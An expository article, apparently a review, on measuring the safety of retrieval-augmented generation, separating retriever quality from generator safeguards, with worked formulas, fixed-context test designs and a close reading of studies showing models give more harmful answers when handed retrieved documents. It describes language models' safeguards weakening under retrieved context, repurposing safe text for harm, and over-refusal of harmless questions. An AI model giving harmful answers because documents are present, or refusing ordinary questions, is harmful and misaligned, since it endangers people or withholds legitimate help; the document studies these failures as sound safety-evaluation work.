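# Separating Retriever Quality from Model Safety in Tests of Retrieval-Augmented Generation

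## Why a weak retriever can make a model look safe

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model reads documents before it answers a question. Without documents, a model can draw only on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. That knowledge goes out of date and leaves out private material such as a company's own files. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the technique its name. The system it describes joined a text-writing model to a searchable index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and many search assistants and company chatbots now work in broadly the same way.

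A RAG system has two main parts, a retriever and a generator. When a user types a question, the retriever ranks the documents in its collection and returns the top few. It ranks them either by matching keywords or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The software pastes the top documents, called the context, into a prompt with the question and a short instruction. The generator, which is a language model, reads the prompt and writes the answer.

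In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) instructed their generators to use only the documents in one setup, and both the documents and their own knowledge in another. But a generator still has its parametric knowledge when it is given documents. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer.

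Developers train generators to refuse harmful requests mostly on prompts without documents, so a generator may behave differently when documents are added. The safety effect of RAG is the change in the rate of harmful answers from a no-retrieval baseline, in which the same generator answers the same questions without documents. If a model gives harmful answers to 6% of questions without documents and 15% with them, the effect is a rise of 9 percentage points. This comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the documents, because the instruction has to change too. In the baseline, An and colleagues told the model to use only its own knowledge.

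The obvious way to measure the effect is an end-to-end test. A researcher sends harmful questions through the whole system, lets the live retriever choose the documents, and has a safety judge (usually another model) label each answer as safe or unsafe. The resulting rate describes the whole system, and treating it as a measure of the generator alone can mislead in two ways.

### Two ways to get a good score

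Suppose a collection contains one article explaining how to forge a certain kind of permit, and a user asks how to do it. If the retriever returns the article, a compliant generator passes on the method and the test records a harmful answer. If the retriever returns a history of permits instead, the same generator may reply that the documents do not contain the answer. This missing-information refusal differs from a safety refusal, in which the generator declines because the request is harmful, but a count of harmful answers does not distinguish between them. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) warns that a poor retriever can make a model look safer than it is in this way.

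A weak generator can produce the same good safety score even with a perfect retriever. To give the harmful answer from a document, a generator has to find the relevant passage and then answer. One model might find the passage for 40% of questions and answer 90% of the time when it does, while another finds it for 90% and answers 40% of the time. Both would give harmful answers to 36% of the questions. But the first has almost no safeguard, so any improvement in its reading would make it less safe, while the second refuses more often than it answers when it finds the passage. An and colleagues found a real case in Gemma-7B, a small Google model whose apparent safety they traced to its poor use of documents.

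Researchers who measure accuracy face the same ambiguity. *Sufficient Context* (2024) opens by asking whether a RAG system's errors occur because the model fails to use its context or because the context lacks the answer.

A fixed-context test takes the live retriever out. The experimenter supplies the documents, so every generator reads the same ones, and can vary them on purpose. Four conditions cover most of the ground:

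- In the oracle condition, the context includes a document known to contain the answer, which in a safety test means the harmful answer.
- In the on-topic condition, the documents concern the subject of the question but do not contain the answer.
- In the random condition, the documents are harmless and have nothing to do with the question.
- In the no-document condition, which is the no-retrieval baseline, the generator sees only the question and an instruction.

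Putting the relevant documents directly in the context, known as the oracle condition, removes the effect of a weak retriever but not of a weak generator. A low rate of harmful answers in this condition can still mean either that the model refused or that it read the documents poorly. To distinguish the two, the experimenter also has to measure how often the same model answers harmless questions correctly when the answer is in the context.

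### How a good retriever can reverse a ranking

The size of the retriever's influence follows from a short formula. Lewis and colleagues wrote the probability of an answer as a sum over the retrieved documents: the probability that the retriever selects a document, times the probability that the generator writes the answer given that document. For a safety test, the answer of interest is a harmful one, and the possible contexts fall into two groups, those that hold the harmful answer and those that are merely on the subject. Averaged over many questions, the sum then has two terms:

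observed harm rate = r × h(oracle) + (1 − r) × h(on-topic)

Here r is the share of questions for which the retriever finds the document containing the answer. If each question has only one such document, r is the retriever's recall. The two values of h are the generator's rates of harmful answers in the oracle and on-topic conditions. An end-to-end test measures only the total, not r and the h values separately.

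Published results show how much a weak retriever can hide. Indira Saravanan and Fraser put the same harmful questions to five open models under all four conditions. Ministral-3-8B, a small model from Mistral, correctly conveyed the harmful answer for 90.7% of questions in the oracle condition and 18.8% in the on-topic condition. For Llama-3.1-8B, a similarly sized model from Meta, the rates were 41.3% and 4.3%. These rates count answers that matched a reference answer. Safety judges flagged answers as harmful at lower rates. Llama is the much safer generator in both conditions.

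Ministral could be paired with a poor retriever (r = 0.2) and Llama with a good one (r = 0.9). Both values of r are invented for illustration.

Ministral: 0.2 × 90.7 + 0.8 × 18.8 = 33.2%

Llama: 0.9 × 41.3 + 0.1 × 4.3 = 37.6%

The less safe model looks safer. Give both models the same retriever and the true order returns, whatever its quality:

| r | Ministral-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 4.3% |
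| 0.2 | 33.2% | 11.7% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 22.8% |
| 0.9 | 83.5% | 37.6% |
| 1 | 90.7% | 41.3% |

Llama cannot score above 41.3% on this formula, and Ministral scores higher than that once r exceeds about 0.31. The order can therefore reverse only if Ministral's retriever misses more than two thirds of the harmful documents.

Retrievers that poor exist. *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy, 2025) tested six retrievers on 520 harmful questions. DPR, an older embedding retriever, ranked the right passage first for 16% of questions, and LLM2Vec, which is built on a language model, did so for 61%. The right passage was in the top five for 34% and 82% of questions, respectively. If both systems pass on a single passage, the estimated answer rate is 30.3% for Ministral with DPR and 27.0% for Llama with LLM2Vec. That gap is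 3.3 points, compared with 36 if both models used LLM2Vec. If the Llama system passes on five passages instead of one, its rate rises to 34.6% and the order reverses. These estimates are rough because they combine retrieval rates from one set of questions with answer rates from another, but they suggest that differences between ordinary retrievers are large enough to hide a large difference between generators.

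A weak retriever can also make RAG appear to improve safety. Without documents, Ministral conveyed the harmful answer for 26.0% of the questions. By the formula, the rate with RAG would be below that baseline if r were below about 0.10, and a researcher would report that RAG had made the model safer. With r = 0.9, the same researcher would report that the rate had risen by more than 57 percentage points.

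The formula assumes that h does not depend on which questions the retriever succeeds on. Strictly, the first term should use the generator's rate on the questions whose documents the retriever found, and the second should use its rate on the questions whose documents the retriever missed, but the formula uses overall averages instead. This makes little difference if retrieval success is roughly unrelated to which questions the generator tends to answer, but there is reason to doubt that it is. In the study by BehnamGhader and colleagues, the retriever BGE-en-icl ranked the right passage first for 61% of questions on cybercrime but only 25% of those on chemical and biological weapons and drugs. Generators also vary across categories in how readily they answer.

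Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions from those two categories, and the generator never gives a harmful answer without the oracle document. With the document, it answers 80% of the cybercrime questions and 20% of the others. The formula, with r = 0.43 and h(oracle) = 50%, predicts a harm rate of 21.5%. The actual rate is 26.9%, because the retriever finds the oracle document more often for cybercrime questions, which the generator is also more likely to answer. If the generator's two rates were swapped, the actual rate would fall to 16.1%, but the formula would still predict 21.5%.

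The formula also simplifies by treating every miss as an on-topic context, although a very bad retriever may return nearly random documents. Ministral conveyed the harmful answer for only 0.9% of questions in the random condition, so with r = 0.2 and only random misses, its rate would be 18.9% instead of 33.2%. A second simplification is that Indira Saravanan and Fraser supplied the oracle document alone, while a live retriever usually delivers it among several others, which may make the answer harder to pick out or change the generator's behavior in some other way.

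### Two questions about the same system

An end-to-end test measures what users of a particular system get, while a fixed-context test measures what a generator does given particular documents. Statisticians who study cause and effect have names for these two quantities that make clear what the experimenter holds fixed.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains total and controlled direct effects with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease or change how the drug works. The total effect of the drug is the change in recovery when patients take aspirin as they normally would. The controlled direct effect is the change when every patient, treated or untreated, takes the same set dose of aspirin. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*,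 also define the controlled direct effect with the intermediate variable set to one specific level for everyone.

In a comparison of two RAG systems, the choice of system corresponds to the drug and the documents to the aspirin. In the worked example, changing from the Llama system to the Ministral system changes the generator and, through the retriever, the documents. The total effect is to lower the harm rate by 4.4 points. But when the documents are held fixed, changing the generator raises the rate, by 49.4 points with the oracle document and by 14.5 points with on-topic documents. These figures do not contradict one another. Each level at which the experimenter might hold the documents has its own controlled direct effect, and Pearl advises choosing the level that matches the policy under consideration.

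An organization about to install an assistant with a settled retriever and collection needs the total effect. The controlled direct effect in the oracle condition is more useful to a developer choosing a generator for a collection that will grow or a retriever that someone will later upgrade, because a better retriever moves the system towards that condition. The on-topic figure is useful to an operator who removes every answer-bearing document from a collection, since the on-topic level then applies to everyone and the operator still needs to know how the generators compare there. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a city sets every home water heater to a safe temperature and then asks whether its program to prevent childhood injuries still does any good.

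The controlled direct effect is also better for identifying causes. In an end-to-end run, the search query, the source and its content all vary together, so Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, fix the web page in advance and then change one thing at a time. However, tests with a fixed context cannot measure how the parts of a live system affect each other. For instance, some generators write or reword their own search queries, so changing the generator also changes the documents retrieved. Indira Saravanan and Fraser acknowledge this limit in their own benchmark and say that a full evaluation would also have to test how the retriever's ranking and query rewording interact with the generator's safety.

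## Gold, mixed and random documents in tests of accuracy

The oracle, on-topic and random conditions come from research on whether RAG systems answer harmless questions correctly. Harmless questions are easier to score than harmful ones because most have a short reference answer that a program can look for in the output.

*MIRAGE* (Park, Moon and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests retrievers and generators both together and separately. It has 7,560 questions and 37,800 chunks of Wikipedia text, five for each question. The chunks are about 330 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

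The questions come from five existing sets that total more than 500,000 questions. The researchers could match 61,165 of these to a Wikipedia article, and for each one they took the five chunks that best matched the article's title. Two models then labelled the chunks. Command R, a Cohere model tuned for RAG, judged whether each chunk supported an answer, and Llama-3.1-8B tried to answer the question from each chunk alone. A chunk counted as relevant only if it passed both checks. The researchers dropped any question that Llama could answer without a chunk. Three people checked the labels on 500 chunks and agreed with 93% to 98% of them.

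This filter makes the oracle condition easier. It kept only questions that a fairly small model had already answered correctly from a chunk, so high oracle scores partly reflect the selection.

Each generator answers every question three times, with no chunk in the base setting, one relevant chunk in the oracle setting, and all five chunks in the mixed setting. At least one of the five is relevant, and the others are mostly on-topic documents. When asked for John Mayne's occupation, a model given the oracle chunk answered that he was a printer, journalist and poet. The mixed context also included two chunks about John Dawson Mayne, a lawyer in Madras, and the model answered "British lawyer".

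GPT-4o answered 45.8% of the questions correctly in the base setting, 87.5% in the mixed setting and 91.1% in the oracle setting. Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, scored 7.4%, 83.7% and 90.2%. Nearly all of GPT-4o's lead came from parametric knowledge, and it almost disappeared once both models had the right chunk.

### Four metrics from three answers

With three answers to each question, each right or wrong, there are eight possible outcomes. Park and colleagues sort them into four metrics, each of which is a share of all the questions:

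| Metric | Base answer | Oracle answer | Mixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise vulnerability | either | right | wrong |
| Context acceptability | either | right | right |
| Context insensitivity | wrong | wrong | either |
| Context misinterpretation | right | wrong | either |

Every outcome falls in exactly one row, so the metrics sum to 1. They also sum in pairs:

noise vulnerability + context acceptability = oracle accuracy

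context insensitivity + context misinterpretation = 1 − oracle accuracy

To compare retrievers, the researchers replaced the fixed mixed context with whatever each retriever ranked highest. These are the results for GPT-4o when the retriever passed on a single chunk:

| Retriever | Top chunk relevant | Noise vulnerability | Context acceptability | Context insensitivity | Context misinterpretation |
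|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 43.25% | 35.73% | 55.42% | 8.29% | 0.57% |
| BGE-Base | 68.94% | 20.57% | 70.57% | 8.29% | 0.57% |
| nv-embed-v2 | 79.40% | 15.38% | 75.76% | 8.29% | 0.57% |

Switching retrievers changed noise vulnerability by 20 points but left context insensitivity and context misinterpretation unchanged, and the same happened with every other generator. The latter two scores could not have changed, because they depend only on the base and oracle answers, which are produced without the retriever. Park and colleagues take the constant scores as a sign that the ability to use context depends solely on the language model, but the scores show only that the design works as intended, not how models behave.

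The name "noise vulnerability" is also misleading in this table because the context holds only one chunk, so the generator has no noise to sort through. If the retriever finds the relevant chunk, the generator is more or less in the oracle setting, and if not, it has only its parametric knowledge. So nearly all of the 35.73% with Contriever must come from missed chunks. In the fixed mixed setting, where a relevant chunk is always present, GPT-4o's accuracy was only 3.7 points below its oracle accuracy.

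Other results show a real effect of noise. When nv-embed-v2 passed Llama-2-7B five chunks instead of three, the retriever's recall rose from 92.6% to 96.4%, but the model's noise vulnerability also rose, from 16.8% to 19.9%. The retriever missed less, so the extra chunks must have caused the additional errors.

The results also include a real example of the reversal that the previous section illustrated with invented retrievers. GPT-4o is a better generator than Llama-2-7B in all three fixed settings, but Llama-2-7B with nv-embed-v2 had a context acceptability of 64.8%, compared with 55.4% for GPT-4o with Contriever.

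Context misinterpretation rates are also hard to compare between models, because they are calculated over all questions, including those a model couldn't answer correctly without documents. GPT-4o's rate was 0.57% and Llama-2-7B's was 0.67%, but Llama-2-7B answered only 6.6% of the questions correctly without documents. Of the questions each model answered correctly without documents, Llama-2-7B got about 10% wrong when given the oracle chunk, and GPT-4o got about 1% wrong.

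### Distracting and random documents

MIRAGE has no random condition. The best-known experiment with one is in *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024), which sorted passages from a collection of 21 million into four types. The gold document is the passage that the question set gives as the source of the answer (called the oracle document here). Other relevant documents also contain the answer. Distracting documents are those that the retriever ranks highly but that do not contain the answer, so they correspond to on-topic documents. If the question is the color of Napoleon's horse, a passage on the color of Joséphine's horse would be distracting. Random documents are drawn from the whole collection.

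They gave four small models the gold document for each of 10,000 questions and added documents of one type at a time. With the gold document placed last, next to the question, Llama-2-7B had these accuracies:

| Documents added | Distracting | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| 14 | 41.2% | 58.6% |
| 18 | 37.8% | 55.9% |

A single distracting document lowered accuracy by almost 14 points. Random documents did much less harm, and with 14 of them the model was slightly more accurate than with the gold document alone. Accuracy depended heavily on the position of the gold document. When it came first, furthest from the question, 18 random documents cut accuracy to 34.7%.

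The paper became known for claiming that random documents can improve accuracy by up to 35%. This is a relative increase from a test with a live retriever, in which Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 18.7% to 25.3% when the researchers added 15 random documents to four retrieved ones.

*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gain from adding random documents and traced most of it to the prompt. The original instruction asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no document contained one, and the software cut off all output after 15 tokens. When the model received only the gold document, many answers were cut short or were needless NO-RES replies. Some of these failures became rarer as the context grew, so the random documents seemed to help because the gold-only baseline was too low. Llama-3-8B was an extreme case, scoring 14.6% with the gold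 document alone and 68.7% with 12 random documents added. With the gold document alone, it mostly wrote placeholder text instead of an answer.

The researchers then used each model's normal chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the NO-RES option. Llama-2-7B now scored 81.3% with the gold document alone and 78.9% with 14 random documents added, while Llama-3-8B scored 87.0% and 85.1%. Across five models, random documents had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. With a second new prompt, which allowed the model to reply that it was unsure, random documents still raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by about 2 points. This prompt also lowered all five models' accuracy with the gold document alone, by 3 to 11 points. The two prompts differ in other ways, but Mazuryk and colleagues think the models probably replied that they were unsure even when the document contained the answer. If so,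 the wording of an instruction can itself cause missing-information refusals.

The harm from distracting documents has held up better, although its size varies widely. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced the label "distracting" with a score. They show a model one passage that lacks the answer, tell it to abstain if the answer is missing, and compute

distracting effect = 1 − P(model abstains | question, passage)

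Adding a passage with a distraction score below 0.2 to the gold passage lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by half a point, while adding one with a score above 0.8 lowered it by 6.7 points. Across seven models, the highly distracting passages lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points.

Amiraz and colleagues also found that adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the retriever's results, made the irrelevant passages near the top of a ranking more distracting. The formula in the previous section gives each generator one fixed rate for on-topic contexts, but that rate may change with the retriever. A better retriever finds the answer more often, but when it misses, the on-topic documents it returns may be more distracting.

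Newer models seem less easily distracted by real documents. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) kept the source document fixed and added either on-topic documents or random ones of similar length. With four added documents, GPT-5-mini scored 70.7% when they were on-topic and 74.8% when they were random, against 76.3% with the source alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no clear difference between the two types.

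Distractors that a model writes to mislead can reduce accuracy far more than random documents do. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, had a language model write a misleading text for each question. On questions that require several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 84% to 33% with these texts but only to 81% with random documents. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, falling from 70% to 63% with the misleading texts and to 41% with random documents. On a safety test of social bias, Gemini's score fell from 94.0% to 60.5%. The paper's discussion wrongly attributes this fall to random documents, but its results show that the misleading texts caused it and that the score with random documents was 90.0%.

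Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, argue that such artificial contexts are unlike what real retrievers return. They ran 11 models with live retrievers over Wikipedia and measured how often the answer with documents was at least as good as the answer without them. Every model scored above 80%. But the measure counts two wrong answers as a success, so a model that got every question wrong without documents would score 100%. This helps explain why some larger models scored lower than smaller ones, since they got more questions right without documents and so had more correct answers to lose.

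### When a document really contains the answer

All these designs depend on the oracle document answering the question, and researchers have checked this in very different ways. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) accepted any passage that contained the answer string, from a collection holding about 2% of Wikipedia. Given these passages, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had got wrong without documents, and got wrong 41.6% of those it had got right. Overall, it was right about 23% of the time. Its predecessor, Qwen2-7B, scored 90.2% with MIRAGE's oracle chunks.

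The newer model probably doesn't read so much worse. Pandey required the output to match the reference answer exactly, but looser scoring added only about 6 points on the questions the model hadn't known. The choice of passages probably explains much of the remaining gap, since a passage that contains an answer such as "London" or "1998" may have nothing to do with the question.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren et al.) offers a better criterion. A context is sufficient if its information supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. On 115 examples with human labels, searching for the reference answer as a string in the context gave the right label for 81%. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the right label for 93% without seeing the reference answer.

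They sorted results by this criterion and found that leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. The models already knew many of these answers and could guess others, such as those to yes-or-no questions. But some correct answers remained after the researchers removed every question the model could answer without documents. In some of these cases, the context supplied one missing piece of information, which the model combined with its own knowledge. An on-topic document can therefore help a model reach an answer that the document does not contain.

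Giving the models documents also made them more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without them and 18.6% with them.

### When the correct answer is the harmful one

In a safety test, the oracle document contains the answer that the model should withhold, so high oracle accuracy is a bad result. Indira Saravanan and Fraser modelled their benchmark of harmful questions on MIRAGE, but simply inverting MIRAGE scores would not measure safety, because a test of accuracy can count both refusals and mistakes as wrong. Luo and colleagues, for example, told their judge to mark refusals as incorrect. The desired behavior in a safety test is only a refusal on grounds of harm.

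Each of the four metrics therefore becomes harder to interpret. Context acceptability would count questions for which the model gives the harmful answer both from the oracle document alone and from a mixture, which is plainly bad. Noise vulnerability would count questions for which it gives that answer from the oracle document but not from the mixture, which would look like safety in a live system. Context insensitivity would combine firm safety refusals with simple failures to read the documents. Context misinterpretation would count harmful answers that the model gives from memory but not with the oracle document, perhaps because an explicit document makes the harm more obvious or because the model misread it.

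The drop in abstentions that Joren and colleagues found is another confound. If documents make a model more likely to answer harmless questions, a rise in harmful answers may partly reflect the same general tendency to answer. Measuring how much requires a comparison with harmless questions.

Amiraz and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 80.6% of harmless questions correctly when given only the gold passage. In the oracle condition of Indira Saravanan and Fraser, the same model answered 41.3% of harmful questions correctly, about half that rate. The gap suggests that the model often refused when it could have read the answer, but the two studies used different questions, prompts and scoring. A proper control would use harmless questions of similar difficulty, the same prompt, and documents of the same kind and length.

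## Eleven models tested with and without a live retriever

Much of the later work on RAG safety builds on an end-to-end test from April 2025. An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, once without documents and once with five documents from a live retriever, and compared the rates of unsafe answers. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are out of date. The design is still worth studying because the researchers added several checks to find out why the rates changed, and each check has its limits.

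The retriever was BM25, a keyword search that ranks a text higher the more of the question's words it contains, with extra weight for rare words. It searched 20.5 million paragraphs of English Wikipedia. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), which reuses the procedure for making this collection, describes how it works. Software splits the articles at paragraph breaks and joins short paragraphs until each piece has at least 1,000 characters. Five pieces therefore add at least 5,000 characters to the prompt.

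BM25 searches using only the question, so all eleven models should have received the same five documents for each question. This rules out the reversal described earlier and makes the experiment work much like a fixed-context test for comparing generators. But nobody chose what the five documents contained. They might contain the harmful answer, touch on the subject or be unrelated to it, depending on what Wikipedia covers and which words the question used.

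Retrieved documents markedly changed the rate of unsafe answers for eight of the eleven models. Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the 5,592 questions without documents (about 17) and to 9.2% with them (more than 500). RAG also changed the kinds of harmful question that the models tended to answer.

### How much the judge's mistakes matter

Llama Guard 2, a safety judge from Meta, labelled the answers. An and colleagues checked its labels and found about 85% of them correct. The test used 16 categories of harm. These included malware and physical harm, but also political campaigning and tailored financial advice, so an "unsafe" answer was not always dangerous. Meta trained the judge on a different list of 11 categories.

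On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 4% of safe answers. It flagged only 0.3% of Llama-3-8B's answers without documents, presumably because most of them were plain refusals, which are easy to recognize as safe. Documents may lead a model to write longer and more substantial answers, which give the judge more chances to wrongly flag something harmless. Some of the rise in flagged answers could therefore come from the judge's errors.

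Misses, by contrast, lower the measured rate. According to Meta, the share of unsafe answers the judge misses ranges from 4% for violent crimes to 28% for self-harm. If it missed 20% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 4% of the safe ones, a measured rate of 9.2% would correspond to a true rate of about 7%. With the same misses and no false alarms, the true rate would be 11.5%. Both figures are far from the baseline, so ordinary errors of this size can't explain the change for Llama-3-8B, but they could easily explain a change of two or three points in another model.

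The uneven miss rates are a bigger problem for the safety profiles. A model could appear safer on self-harm than on violent crime only because the judge misses more of its bad answers on self-harm. Comparing results within one category with and without documents is more reliable, if the documents do not change how often the judge errs.

### Splitting the results by document safety

The obvious explanation for the rise is that BM25 found harmful documents and the models repeated them. To test it, An and colleagues labelled the retrieved documents as safe or unsafe and sorted the answers accordingly. For 94.7% of the questions, the documents came out as safe. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with approximate counts worked out from the percentages:

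| Label of the documents | Share of questions | Questions | Unsafe answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 94.7% | 5,296 | 418 | 7.9% |
| Unsafe | 5.3% | 296 | 93 | 31.5% |

The two groups should average out to the overall rate, and they do:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.48% + 1.67% = 9.15%

If the questions with unsafe documents had produced unsafe answers at the same rate as the other questions, the overall rate would have been 7.9% instead of 9.2%. By this estimate, unsafe documents account for only about 1.3 points of the 8.9-point rise.

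This inference comes from observational data, because the researchers did not test the same question with both safe and unsafe documents. BM25 determined which questions drew unsafe documents, and those questions are concentrated on malware. Llama-3-8B may answer malware questions more readily whatever documents it is given.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose document safety has no effect, and the model gives unsafe answers to 35% of malware questions and 5% of all others. Suppose also that malware makes up 85% of the questions with unsafe documents but only 10% of those with safe ones. The model would then give unsafe answers to 30.5% of the questions with unsafe documents and 8% of those with safe ones, close to the 31.5% and 7.9% in the table. The gap in the table is therefore weak evidence about how much an unsafe document changes a model's answer. A comparison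 within the malware category would be better, and swapping the documents for the same question would be better still.

The conclusion that unsafe documents explain little of the rise is much better supported, because it doesn't require comparing the groups. About 93 unsafe answers came with unsafe documents, and even if the documents caused all of them, they would add only 1.7 points to the overall rate. The model gave about 418 unsafe answers with documents labelled safe, but only about 17 to the whole set of questions without documents. So at least 400 of the additional unsafe answers, or 7.2 points of the rise, came with documents labelled safe, however the malware questions were distributed.

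### When a safe label is wrong or beside the point

That bound depends on the labels, and the labelling leaned towards "safe". A document counted as unsafe only if two judges agreed, and An and colleagues then corrected false alarms by hand, but not misses. A later study by She and colleagues found that harmless Wikipedia text makes safety judges more likely to answer "safe", which is another reason to suspect that some unsafe documents were labelled safe.

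If each judge missed 28% of unsafe documents, the worst rate Meta gives for any category, and their misses were independent, both would flag only about 52% of those documents. The true number of questions with unsafe documents would then be around 570 instead of 296. If the model gave unsafe answers to the overlooked questions at the same 31.5% rate, unsafe documents would explain about 87 more of the unsafe answers. About 330 would remain, a rate of 6.6% among the questions whose documents really were safe. This is only a rough guide because Meta measured those miss rates on answers, not encyclopedia paragraphs, but the labelling would have to be far worse to overturn the result.

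If Llama-3-8B's rate stayed at 0.3% whenever its documents were truly safe, about 24% of the sets labelled safe would have to be mislabelled to produce a rate of 7.9%. In that case, the judges would have missed more than four out of five unsafe sets.

A more serious objection is that a safe document can still contain a harmful answer. A paragraph on the history of a weapon may state in neutral prose what the weapon was made of, and a judge could reasonably call it safe. Yet it would be an oracle document for a user who asks what to buy. Wikipedia has plenty of this material, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser later drew 987 harmful questions from it, each with a passage containing the answer. An and colleagues sorted their documents by how harmful the text was, not by whether it answered the question, so the safe group mixes oracle documents with on-topic and irrelevant ones. This makes the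 24% look less far-fetched, because it doesn't require a judge to have made a mistake.

The split therefore shows that removing documents a judge calls unsafe would have prevented few of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers, although the information in the retrieved documents may still have mattered.

The small contribution of unsafe documents is also specific to this collection and retriever. Wikipedia's editors remove many dangerous instructions, and BM25 often misses passages that share few words with the question. With a less carefully edited collection or a better retriever, the share of questions with unsafe documents could be much larger. If it were 30% and the two rates stayed the same, the overall rate would be 15%, and unsafe documents would account for about 7 points. The two rates would probably change, though, because they partly reflect which questions fell into each group.

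### The change of instruction

The instruction also changed between the two main arms of the experiment, from own knowledge only to documents only, and this alone might affect how readily a model refuses. A third arm, in which the model could use both, helps to narrow this down:

| Instruction | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge only | Tested | Not tested |
| Documents only | Not tested | Tested |
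| Documents and own knowledge | Not tested | Tested |

The two arms with documents had nearly the same rates of unsafe answers, so permission to use parametric knowledge made little difference once the models had documents. The unsafe material may have come mostly from the documents. Equally, the models may have used their parametric knowledge whether or not they had permission.

The third arm cannot isolate the effect of asking a model to work from documents at all. Both instructions in the arms with documents present the request as a reading task, and the baseline instruction does not. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) suggests that this kind of framing matters. It attributes the lower refusal rates of models with search tools partly to instructions such as "search the web" or "summarize content", which may direct a model towards completing the task and away from considering whether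 it should. The experiment by An and colleagues has no arm that could test this proposed explanation. It would help to fill the empty cell in the table where a model gets the "documents and own knowledge" instruction with no documents attached. If a model became less safe in that condition, the wording of the prompt would be the cause.

For the same reason, the rise from 0.3% to 9.2% is best read as the effect of switching from one complete prompt to another. A company whose model becomes less safe after it adds retrieval can't tell from the total increase whether to rewrite the instruction or clean up the collection.

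### Why Gemma-7B looked safe

An and colleagues tested whether a low rate of unsafe answers came from models reading the retrieved documents poorly, using 445 harmless questions whose answers were in those documents. The model had to find the answer among several documents, so the test resembles MIRAGE's mixed setting more than its oracle setting.

Gemma-7B answered only 42.5% of these questions correctly, refused 22.2%, and got about 35% wrong. Its apparently good safety score with RAG is therefore weak evidence about its safeguards.

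These questions were harmless and the documents contained the information needed to answer them, so each refusal was either an over-refusal or a mistaken claim that information was missing. Both kinds of refusal would lower the rate of unsafe answers on the harmful questions and make the model annoying to use.

Accuracy on the harmless questions is more useful as a warning about weak reading than as a way to correct for it. When accuracy is low, a low rate of unsafe answers should not count as evidence of good safeguards. High accuracy makes weak reading a less likely explanation, though harmful questions may still be harder to answer from documents than the harmless ones in the check. Dividing the rate of unsafe answers by accuracy would give a model with 5% unsafe answers and 42.5% accuracy an adjusted rate of about 12%, but this assumes that every unsafe answer required the model to find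 something in the documents. A model can also write a harmful answer from memory, and the correction makes no sense for those answers.

The 445 questions are also a favorable selection, because they include only those for which BM25, a keyword search, succeeded. Keyword search succeeds most easily when the question and the document use the same words. A model that struggles here would probably do worse on questions phrased differently from their source.

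### Random documents as a test of memory

An and colleagues also measured how much the models rely on parametric knowledge when they are supposed to use documents. They gave the models harmless questions with random documents, so a correct answer nearly always had to come from memory. Phi-3-Medium, a Microsoft model, still answered 28.8% of the questions correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1.9% correctly.

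Claude's low score is a sign that it followed the instruction to use only the documents, since a model that does so should reply that they do not contain the answer. The score does not show that Claude knew less. It depends on both how much a model knows and how willing it is to go beyond its documents. Dividing the score by the same model's accuracy with no documents would separate the two. A model that gives 28.8% of the answers ignores the instruction almost completely if it knows 30% of them, but only about a third of the time if it knows 80%.

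Claude's published rate of 1.9% on the random-document check cannot be a simple share of 445 questions, because eight correct answers would be 1.8% and nine would be 2.0%. The check must have used a different number of questions or averaged several runs. The scores from the two capability checks may therefore not come from the same questions, though this hardly affects a gap as wide as the one between Claude and Phi-3-Medium.

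Most importantly, An and colleagues paired random documents only with harmless questions, so their results cannot show whether Llama-3-8B became less safe because its documents were related to the harmful question or simply because it had documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser built their four-condition benchmark partly to fill this gap.

An and colleagues varied the number of documents given with harmful questions, and models gave unsafe answers more often as they received more documents. This is evidence that the documents themselves contribute, because the instruction can stay the same while their number grows. It is unclear how they contribute, because each additional document lengthens the prompt, which alone may weaken a model's safeguards, and also gives the model another chance to find something it can use.

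### Unsafe answers from safe documents

An and colleagues also describe two ways a model given safe documents can still produce an unsafe answer. One is repurposing, in which the model uses harmless information from a document for a harmful purpose. For instance, a page on how shops detect theft could supply every fact in a list of precautions for a thief.

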